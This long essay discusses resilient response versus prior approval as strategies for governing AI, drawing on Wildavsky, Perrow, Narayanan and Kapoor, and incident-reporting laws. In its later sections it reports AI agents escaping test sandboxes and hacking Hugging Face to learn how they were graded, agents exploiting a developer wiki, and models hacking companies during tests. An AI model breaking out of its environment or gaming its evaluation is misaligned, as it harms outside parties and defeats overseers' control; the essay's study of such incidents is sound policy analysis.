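# Resilient response as a governance strategy: learning from failures, fixing them and sharing what was learned

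## Two ways to govern a new technology

Resilient response is a strategy for governing a technology when nobody can identify all of its dangers in advance. A society lets people use the technology, watches for failures, fixes them quickly and shares what it learns, so that later failures do less harm. The familiar alternative is to require evidence of safety before people can use the technology. Governments have had to choose between the two strategies, or combine them, for drugs, chemicals, vehicles and software, and now face the same choice for artificial intelligence (AI).

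In the European Union, a vehicle needs type approval from a national authority before it may go on the road. The Dutch authority, RDW, spent more than a year and a half examining Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD Supervised, on a test track and on public roads before approving it for the Netherlands in April 2026. The software steers and brakes, but the driver remains responsible. Tesla must also check any later update with RDW ahead of time, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*.

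In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks them once they are in use. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, cars that have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had certified that the cars met every applicable standard, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the basis for that certification the day service began (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

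Neither regulator keeps strictly to one method. The American one has safety standards that apply from the start, and the Dutch one continues to monitor the approved software on the road (RDW, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*). In November 2026 RDW accepted Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the software may exceed a speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). RDW had approved the earlier margin after eighteen months of testing, yet Tesla itself wanted to tighten it about seven months later. Prior approval also takes time. American drivers could already subscribe to their version of the software when the Dutch approval came, while approval for the whole EU still awaited a vote of the member states, possibly on 15 December according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

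The Dutch method relies mainly on anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harm before a technology comes into use. Lawyers call this *ex ante* prevention. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt, including to harms nobody foresaw. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky popularized this pair of terms, and *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky) briefly explains what each requires. Resilient response is what a society does when it detects a technology's failures in use, fixes them and shares what it learned.

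### Four approaches

In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) sorted the tools of technology governance into four types. Risk analysis and precaution apply before any harm occurs, while liability and resilience apply afterward.

Risk analysis uses scientific data to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, then applies a rule such as cost-benefit analysis to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It suits a new industrial chemical, because laboratories can test the substance on cells and animals, and computer models can predict much of its toxicity from its structure. Those models fail for most nanomaterials, whose toxicity also depends on particle size and surface. Even for familiar poisons, risk estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Marchant and Stevens note that estimates of the risk from furans and dioxins can differ 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence.

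Under precaution, whoever wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe. The two legal scholars would apply this principle to experiments that make the H5N1 influenza virus more contagious, where an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. They consider it inadequate as a general rule. Most of its supporters have declined to specify how much doubt should trigger it or what evidence would satisfy it, and it usually doesn't account for the harm of going without the technology.

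Under liability, whoever caused the damage pays for it. Courts deal with injuries that have already happened, victims receive compensation, and manufacturers have a reason to take care. But someone has to prove the cause. Marchant and Stevens imagine a person whose lungs are damaged by breathing carbon nanotubes. Many firms make or use nanotubes, and no studies of exposed human populations existed when Marchant and Stevens wrote. The damage may take decades to appear, and by then the manufacturer may have gone out of business. Compensation also has limits, since money could not make up for what asbestos victims lost and prevention would have been far better.

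Resilience also deals with harm that has already begun, but it aims to keep the damage small and short. Marchant and Stevens class it as permissive, along with risk analysis, because it lets the technology go ahead. They class liability as prohibitive, along with precaution. Liability fits a little oddly there, since a firm that fears lawsuits may still sell what it likes, so the grid is best treated as a rough sorting.

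They used AI as their example of a technology that resilience could govern. They knew of the fear that a superintelligence might one day destroy humanity, but they thought such risks too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. They recommended monitoring for early signs of real danger, and "kill switches" in case it came. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that presents AI as a normal technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later adopted the four-part scheme and made resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk.

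In the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert synthesis for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe some risks from the most capable AI as already causing documented harm, and others as uncertain but possibly severe. The documented harm weakens the 2017 judgement's premise that the risks were distant. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also found that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use, which strengthens the case against relying on prediction. Marchant and Stevens themselves accept that prevention has a much stronger claim where the likely harm is serious and irreversible, so the right approach for AI depends on the harm in question.

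### Preparing for harm nobody has predicted

Resilience measures take effect once something has gone wrong, but people plan and install them in advance, as Marchant and Stevens point out. Calling resilience an after-the-fact approach can therefore mislead. A backup generator, for example, helps a hospital only if the hospital bought it before the power failed. Planners do not need to know what form the harm will take. A power company preparing for storms cannot say which lines will fall, but it can arrange for fewer households to lose electricity and for crews to reconnect them sooner.

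Some of the preparation is physical or financial. Governments and firms can stockpile supplies, build redundant systems, set aside money for damage or install a switch that disables a dangerous machine. Marchant and Stevens call these substantive measures. Their other category, procedural measures, consists of ways to detect problems and revise decisions, such as monitoring a product after it goes on sale, reviewing a rule on a fixed date, or letting a rule lapse unless someone renews it.

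The procedural kind may matter more. Many major American regulations take six to eight years to complete, and amending one is equally burdensome, so a regulator that learns of a failure may have no quick way to act on it. California planned for this in 1990, when it required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales by 1998 and 10% by 2003. The state's air board doubted that the industry could meet the schedule, so it committed to a review every two years, and it eventually relaxed the targets.

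### The response loop

Resilient response runs through seven stages. Each needs something from the stage before, and the process can stall at any of the hand-overs.

| Stage | What happens | What the next stage receives |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A system causes harm or comes close to it | Traces, such as damage, logs and witnesses |
| Detection | Someone notices and recognises a failure | A known event |
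| Report | That person tells somebody who can act | A record to compare with similar ones |
| Diagnosis | Investigators work out the cause | A fault that engineers can remove |
| Fix | The developer changes the system or the way people use it | A tested remedy |
| Dissemination | The developer or a public body tells everyone exposed | A warning, with instructions |
| Uptake | Those exposed apply the remedy | Protection, and evidence of whether the remedy works |

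Uptake leads back to the start of the loop, because new failures reveal a poor remedy. An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Either can start the loop, but a near miss does so without serious harm.

The response to a flaw in Tesla's American software has gone through part of the cycle of learning from failures, fixing them and sharing what was learned. The failures were crashes in poor visibility. A standing federal order requires manufacturers to report crashes that involve such software. NHTSA's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency learned of seven under that order or through the press. In October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.4 million cars. By March 2026 it had widened the inquiry to 3.2 million cars and raised it to an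 engineering analysis, which it must carry out before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

By then, investigators were concerned that the software did not properly detect when its cameras could no longer see well, and so did not warn the driver, Transport Topics reported. Tesla's update to address the problem might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation*. Either the diagnosis or the remedy was incomplete. Tesla can send new software to its cars over the air, but good uptake does not help much when the fix is partial, because an updated car still has the rest of the flaw.

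The case is also slow. NHTSA took about 17 months to move from the first inquiry to the engineering analysis, which typically takes up to 18 more months to complete, according to Electrek. A decision on a recall could therefore take nearly three years. Two of the hand-overs also look weak. NHTSA has a separate inquiry open into how Tesla reports crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that parts of the records in the federal filings were blacked out, which limits what other carmakers, researchers and drivers can learn from them.

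The visibility flaw can cause a crash without anyone intending it. Other software flaws do the most harm when an attacker finds them, and computer security has specific terms for these cases. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what it should not. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability or blocks its use.

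Suppose a common program for opening pictures runs commands hidden in specially prepared files. A researcher notices the program crash, works out why and writes to its maintainers, who rewrite the faulty lines and publish a patch. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The number is made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, and people use it to be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Administrators look it up, check whether their machines run the affected version and install the patch. The exposure window is the time before they do so, when anyone with an exploit can attack those machines. Attackers also see the announcement, so the offense-defense balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, matters a great deal in this field.

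Responding to a whole new hazard follows the same loop as fixing a single flaw. The time from the hazard's arrival until most of those exposed have protection can be called the adjustment period.

AI makes particular stages of resilient response harder. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, so its failures may be of a kind that nobody has learned to recognise. An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or sending messages, with limited human direction, so it can do damage before its operator notices anything. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall existing copies, so uptake of the fix depends entirely on the people who have them.

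### Neglect, and recovery without learning

Resilient response and leaving a technology alone both let people use it, but resilient response also gives companies duties and regulators powers. American carmakers, for example, must report certain crashes, and the regulator can investigate and seek a recall. If the government did nothing, officials would learn of the crashes from newspapers, if at all. Marchant and Stevens acknowledge that their approach is related to "permissionless innovation", the writer Adam Thierer's name for the view that experiments with new technology should be allowed by default and that people can deal with any problems later. They offer resilience as the backstop that such a policy needs.

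Narayanan and Kapoor's version of resilience calls for early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. A country that adopted the permissive half of their programme but put off these measures would in effect be doing nothing. Governments also still need prevention, which resilience measures "cannot and should not" entirely replace, according to an ASU College of Law summary of Marchant and Stevens's article.

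Emergency recovery is easier to mistake for resilient response because people are visibly working on the problem. Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it, and adapting to be less vulnerable to the next one. Their term covers more than response, since resisting includes preventive steps such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They found little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI, though they rate the procedures for responding to cyberattacks as relatively mature.

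Those procedures show how an organization can recover without adapting. When criminals lock a company's files and demand a ransom, the company can restore everything from offline backups without paying. It has then recovered, but the criminals can still get in the same way. The attack leads to better protection only after investigators find how the criminals got in, the company closes the gap, and other users of the same software learn about it and close theirs.

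## The argument for learning by trial and error

A company that investigates a break-in learns how to stop the next one, but it has to suffer the break-in first. Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies often have no better way to learn about a new technology. He made the case on 1 April 1979, four days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that the accident, despite appearances, did not refute his recent article in the magazine, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All".

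His target was a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee against harm. The steam engine, he wrote, would never have survived such a test. His letter and his later work support an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot discover many of a technology's hazards until somebody uses it.
2. Forbidding a trial does not remove risk. People stay exposed to older hazards that the new technology might have reduced, and they also bear the cost of the ban.
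3. Small failures in use yield knowledge that analysis beforehand cannot, and later users benefit from it.
4. General resources such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity protect people against dangers that nobody foresaw. A specific precaution protects them only against the danger its designers had in mind.
5. A society that allows trials and corrects its errors will therefore usually end up safer than one that demands proof of safety first.

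### When prevention is the better choice

The conclusion is only about what usually happens. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky, anticipation works best when planners know what kind of harm to expect and how probable it is, and have a remedy that will not make things worse. Typhoid in a city's drinking water clearly meets these conditions, because doctors know the disease and how it spreads through dirty water, and chlorine kills the bacteria. If planners don't know where the danger will come from, they may spend their money on the wrong precaution and have less left for whatever does go wrong.

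Wildavsky also wrote in the letter that he would rely more on resilience the more he trusted later generations to choose wisely. He accepted that a society which left everything to resilience would overload its capacity to respond, so he would guard in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils.

These standards conflict when a hazard is among the most dangerous but nobody can estimate its probability or name a remedy. Society should guard against such a hazard by the letter's standard, but the hazard does not meet the knowledge conditions. The usual response is to lean toward caution when the stakes are high. Wildavsky rejected this, arguing that a risk assessment already weighs each outcome by how awful it would be, so anyone who adds caution afterward counts the same fear twice. His argument is reasonable when someone has a usable probability. When nobody does, no assessment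 exists that could already include the caution. Much of the disagreement about catastrophic risks from AI concerns hazards of this kind.

### Testing the premises

The easiest premise to support is that some hazards stay hidden until use. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool could draw on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

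However, someone could have caught that fault earlier by checking the inputs, and the essay's other examples are similar. Microsoft's Bing chatbot went wrong in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Failures that are called unforeseeable are sometimes ones that nobody checked for, and a society that is too relaxed about trial and error gives developers less reason to check.

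Wildavsky was also right that bans can do harm. He wanted people to compare nuclear power with the other energy sources likely to be available over the next decade, at the prices they would pay, and he pointed out that more expensive energy hurts the poor. But the comparison can favor either the new technology or the alternatives, and someone has to make it for each technology. The argument is also weaker against delay than against prohibition, because a year spent testing a product leaves people with the old hazard for only one more year. Wildavsky answered that testers cannot prove that no harm will occur without ruling out one hypothetical danger after another, at great expense. That is a good reason to limit testing, but hardly a reason to skip it.

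People can learn from a failure only when they can see it and trace its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. Social media companies have used recommendation algorithms on the public for years, yet researchers still disagree about the harm.

Self-driving cars support Wildavsky's argument better, since developers did learn by driving, collecting data and improving the software. The process took over two decades because safety concerns limited how far each round of testing could go. These restricted trials fell between the free experimentation he defended and prohibition, which he feared.

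Wildavsky's strongest evidence for relying on general resources is historical. Wildavsky and Wildavsky report that the American death rate fell from about 1,622 per 100,000 people a year at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003, and that deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88%. They also quote the writer Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

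These figures don't separate the effects of wealth from those of prevention. Typhoid killed about 27 Americans per 100,000 a year in the early 1900s and almost none by mid-century, partly because cities had begun to treat their water. Cities needed wealth to build waterworks, but engineers also had to anticipate the disease. Chlorination fits Wildavsky's second premise, because it can form chloroform, a weak carcinogen, and a city that refused it for that reason would have kept a far larger danger. General resources and specific precautions worked together, so this history is weak evidence for choosing one over the other.

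### Accidents that leave no time to learn

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open, but an indicator in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will have such accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power but keep and improve systems such as air travel and chemical plants.

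Wildavsky's argument holds only if there is time between an error and a catastrophe, and tight coupling shortens or removes that time. Complexity also makes each lesson less useful, since the next accident may come from a different combination of faults.

Wildavsky shared some of this suspicion of elaborate safety systems. *Searching for Safety* has a chapter on whether more safety devices make nuclear plants safer. His own remedy was variety, and in his letter he opposed relying on any single energy source. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it came to dominate the industry.

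Engineers and regulators can also loosen the coupling. Automated high-frequency trading is thought to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, which halt a market when prices move too far. This works for a stock market because traders can wait a few minutes without much harm, but a reactor core keeps producing heat after the operators shut it down. Perrow's objection therefore holds for systems that nobody can pause, while for others it is mostly a reason to build in a way to pause them before the first bad failure happens.

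### Organizations that try not to fail

Todd La Porte, a political scientist at Berkeley, studied organizations whose main hazards are too dangerous to learn about by failing. He and Paula Consolini described them in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), using examples such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, where a single mistake can kill many people. Staff train constantly and check one another's work. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem may take charge regardless of rank.

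These organizations are a problem for Wildavsky's claim that "Without error there is no learning," because they learn a great deal while having very few serious accidents. A defender of Wildavsky can reply that they still learn from errors, but only from small slips and near misses, and that carrier crews inherited many of their procedures from people who had watched earlier aircraft crash. I think this history is sound, but a defender who makes this reply also accepts that organizations can keep learning with very few serious accidents, which is an important concession.

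 The errors that teach need not be the ones that hurt people.

Their methods also have limits. Air traffic controllers run a mature system and can rehearse for its dangers because they know them well. A company that releases a new kind of product every few months knows much less about which dangers to rehearse for.

### People who never agreed to the trial

One objection to learning by trial and error is that the errors can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Patients in a drug trial learn about the risks and can refuse to take part, but pedestrians on a road with experimental cars have no such choice, and neither did the people who lived near Three Mile Island. This objection is about fairness, so it applies even if the trial makes society safer overall.

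Wildavsky replied that refusing a risk also distributes risk. He thought the relevant question was who would bear which kinds, and the people who would be poorer without cheap energy had not agreed to a ban either. This is a good answer to anyone who demands everybody's consent, because no policy could meet that standard. But the burdens imposed by a trial and by a ban are not equal, because a company that runs a trial chooses to do so, profits from it, and can often limit how many people it exposes. It can reasonably be expected to give bystanders a warning, compensation and some way to halt the trial. Wildavsky includes no such duties in his letter, which weakens his argument.

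### The case against nonproliferation

In the AI debate, critics compare nonproliferation with "trial without error". Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability. Governments might control exports of advanced chips, require a licence to build powerful models or ban open-weight ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach and want policymakers to invest in resilience.

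Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a criminal asks for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company, without revealing the rest of the plan. The same text could be used for marketing or for phishing, which is tricking someone into giving away a password. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers, so Narayanan and Kapoor would place the main defences at later stages of the attack, in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the purchase of materials and the screening of orders.

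Advocates of resilience also argue that nonproliferation, which restricts AI to a few companies, is brittle. It may work well until someone leaks a model's parameters or finds a cheaper way to train one, and then society has few other defenses. Many organizations already publish their methods, and training costs keep falling. Restricting AI to a few companies also means that many products depend on the same model and share its flaws. Computer worms in the 2000s could spread for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

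Brittleness is a strong objection to relying on nonproliferation alone, but a weaker one to using it alongside other defences, since a barrier that will eventually fail can still be useful until then. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions draw attention away from sturdier defences, which is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. They also admit that releasing open models, which they favour because it would spread defensive tools and reduce the power of a few firms, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

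### What counts as extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They gave three marks of an "extraordinary" government intervention:

- It restricts activity because of harm that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as a developer whose product a criminal might misuse.
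- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The marks are useful, although the second rests on a contestable view of responsibility. A bystander harmed by a risky release could likewise complain that the developer imposed a burden on someone who had no part in the decision.

A case that began the month before the essay shows how the marks apply. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. The White House then asked the company not to widen access further, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The request was precautionary, applied to the developer and did not go through Congress, but it was not a ban.

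The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raised the related worry that officials could use safety reviews to punish a company that displeased them. The government had just clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models. This worry is a good argument for putting such powers under law, but it doesn't settle whether limiting access to Mythos was sensible.

Lawfare reported that in early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Kapoor and Narayanan had already placed a rumoured order of this sort low on their scale. They thought it could give defenders more time to prepare if it was done well. Their position therefore allows some delay, and the dispute is partly about how much.

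### Encryption and bug-finding tools

Kapoor and Narayanan draw on two precedents from computing. In the first, the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It imposed export controls, proposed backdoors through which officials could read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions. Encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping, so permanent controls would have done a lot of harm.

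The encryption precedent is a fair warning that a ban can destroy benefits. But encryption is mainly a protective tool, and its spread directly made ordinary users safer. A model that can break into computers helps attackers as soon as they get it, while defenders still have to fix the flaws it finds. Kapoor and Narayanan's history also includes dynamite, which terrorists used widely and which led to more government surveillance. Anyone who argues from precedent has to explain why AI is more like encryption than dynamite.

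Automated bug-finding is a closer comparison. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it fail. Fuzzers and similar tools, which anyone could download, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders could make better use of these tools than attackers because they had better access to their own systems, and the tools became a standard part of software security. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already absorbed one jump to superhuman bug-finding without extraordinary controls.

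Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that computer security went through a rough period when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. AI may also remove a limit that helped defenders before. A fuzzer typically reports a crash, which someone with skill still has to turn into a working exploit. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) describes a "deluge" of vulnerabilities that AI models are finding and exploiting. The older tools are evidence that defenders can benefit from automation, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when attackers no longer need that skill, especially to the schools, hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves consider poorly defended.

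### Thompson's objection

The May essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the idea of AI as a normal technology but doubts that it covers the dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) grants that earlier technologies also produced bubbles, job losses and contests between attack and defence, but asks what would follow if AI were not a normal technology. People who expect superintelligence think that AI will learn to write its own code and build better versions of itself, a process called recursive self-improvement. Thompson observes that cars changed the world but never transformed themselves in this way. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will reach recursive self-improvement by 2028.

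According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly. He disagrees with them about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI can develop abilities that even its developers did not expect. He thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

Thompson agrees with Wildavsky that people cannot know a technology's hazards beforehand, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion is right depends mainly on how bad an unknown hazard might be. Trying the technology and watching closely makes more sense than holding back if the worst surprise is a damaging failure that people can repair, but not if it could be an irrecoverable harm.

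Kapoor and Narayanan reply that Thompson is vague about the restrictions he wants, and that without a clear limit governments will keep demanding more. One of their own examples suggests that lawmakers can limit this escalation. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. Legislators narrowed it through the normal process, and the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

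### What carries over to AI

Some of Wildavsky's reasoning applies well to AI. Developers miss faults that later appear in use, and restrictions on AI also hinder defenders, who use it too. Google, for example, added language models to the fuzzing tools it uses on open-source software, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The reasoning about general defences also applies, at least in principle. An email filter can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, although this doesn't show that a government will pay for enough protection in time.

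The assumption that small failures will come first is less secure. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that organizations would give an AI system important work only after it had proved reliable at less critical tasks. Many organizations do behave that way, but attackers have no reason to wait, as Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a year later. A system may also act without permission. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. The harm reached an outside company while the system was still being tested. People did learn from the incident, so it also supports Wildavsky, although nobody had chosen to run that trial.

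Wildavsky also assumed that lessons from one generation of a technology would help with the next. Engineers who found a weak boiler could build a stronger one because they understood and controlled the changes between designs. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes the fear that AI models will train their successors with no human involved. The next system could then differ from the last in ways its makers had not chosen, and a fix for this year's model might not work on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that "speed limits" will slow AI progress and that advanced AI will spread slowly. The history of steam engines and electricity cannot settle that disagreement, since neither technology could improve itself.

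Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The astronomers could make those measurements from a safe distance. Researchers can study AI systems in laboratories, but this is not always safe, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test. Some of the evidence they most need may also appear only when a powerful system has real opportunities to do harm.

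## Reporting: how failures come to light

A failure teaches something only if somebody notices it and tells people who can act on it. In 2026, the people who noticed AI failures were often outsiders. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems stored results on DseWiki, a German site for software developers, and left links, answers and hints there for later agents. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Four cybersecurity experts discovered this and published their findings. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The European Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when.

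GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, found that the public had learned of the year's incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. Laws in several jurisdictions already required companies to report serious incidents, so GovAI concluded that these laws had important gaps.

### Why failures go unreported

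Failures often go unnoticed because nobody is looking for them. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. Before that search, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no such cases. Signs of a coming incident are also often scattered across a company's records and soon overwritten, so the Commission wants developers to track them continuously, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

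A company that finds a failure has legal reasons to keep quiet about it. A candid report sets out what went wrong, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

Companies also worry about their reputations, because one that admits a failure can look worse than a rival that says nothing. In July 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that other companies' silence was weak evidence that their models had not escaped. Meta later disclosed incidents too. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta,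 2026), Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

A government can encourage companies to report failures by fining those that hide them. It can also protect people who admit failures, as American aviation has done for fifty years.

### Aviation's confidential reports

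In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had an obvious reason to distrust it, since the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and it works roughly like this:

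- **Who reports.** Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others describe an unsafe event or a close call, including their own mistakes. Reporting is voluntary.
- **What protection they get.** The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation but waives the fine or suspension. The person must have reported within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have a clean record for the previous five years. Crimes and accidents get no protection.
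- **Who reads the reports.** NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, read each one and may telephone the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the person.
- **What comes out.** NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a database that anyone can search.

Reporting to the system is voluntary, so the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is. NASA also cannot order anyone to fix anything. But a report like the United crew's would now reach people outside the airline.

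The protection is valuable to pilots because the FAA can otherwise punish them. If no law forbids what an AI company did, the company gains much less from a promise not to punish it, although it may still want protection from lawsuits.

### What AI companies must report

AI laws require companies to report failures, and companies that don't can be fined. California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets a general duty to report, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds detail for companies that sign it.

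The American laws, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Much of the definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

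| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment. The code includes serious cybersecurity breaches |
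| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| By when | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
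| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of annual sales |

Both states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, this warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae. National Law Review explains that the 72 hours can start before a New York developer has final confirmation, so the developer cannot safely wait for its own investigation to finish. In both states every frontier developer must report, but the fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

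New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies to the same rare events. An earlier version of the New York bill would have required reports even when serious harm was only a potential outcome, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The final version adopted California's definition. Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027.

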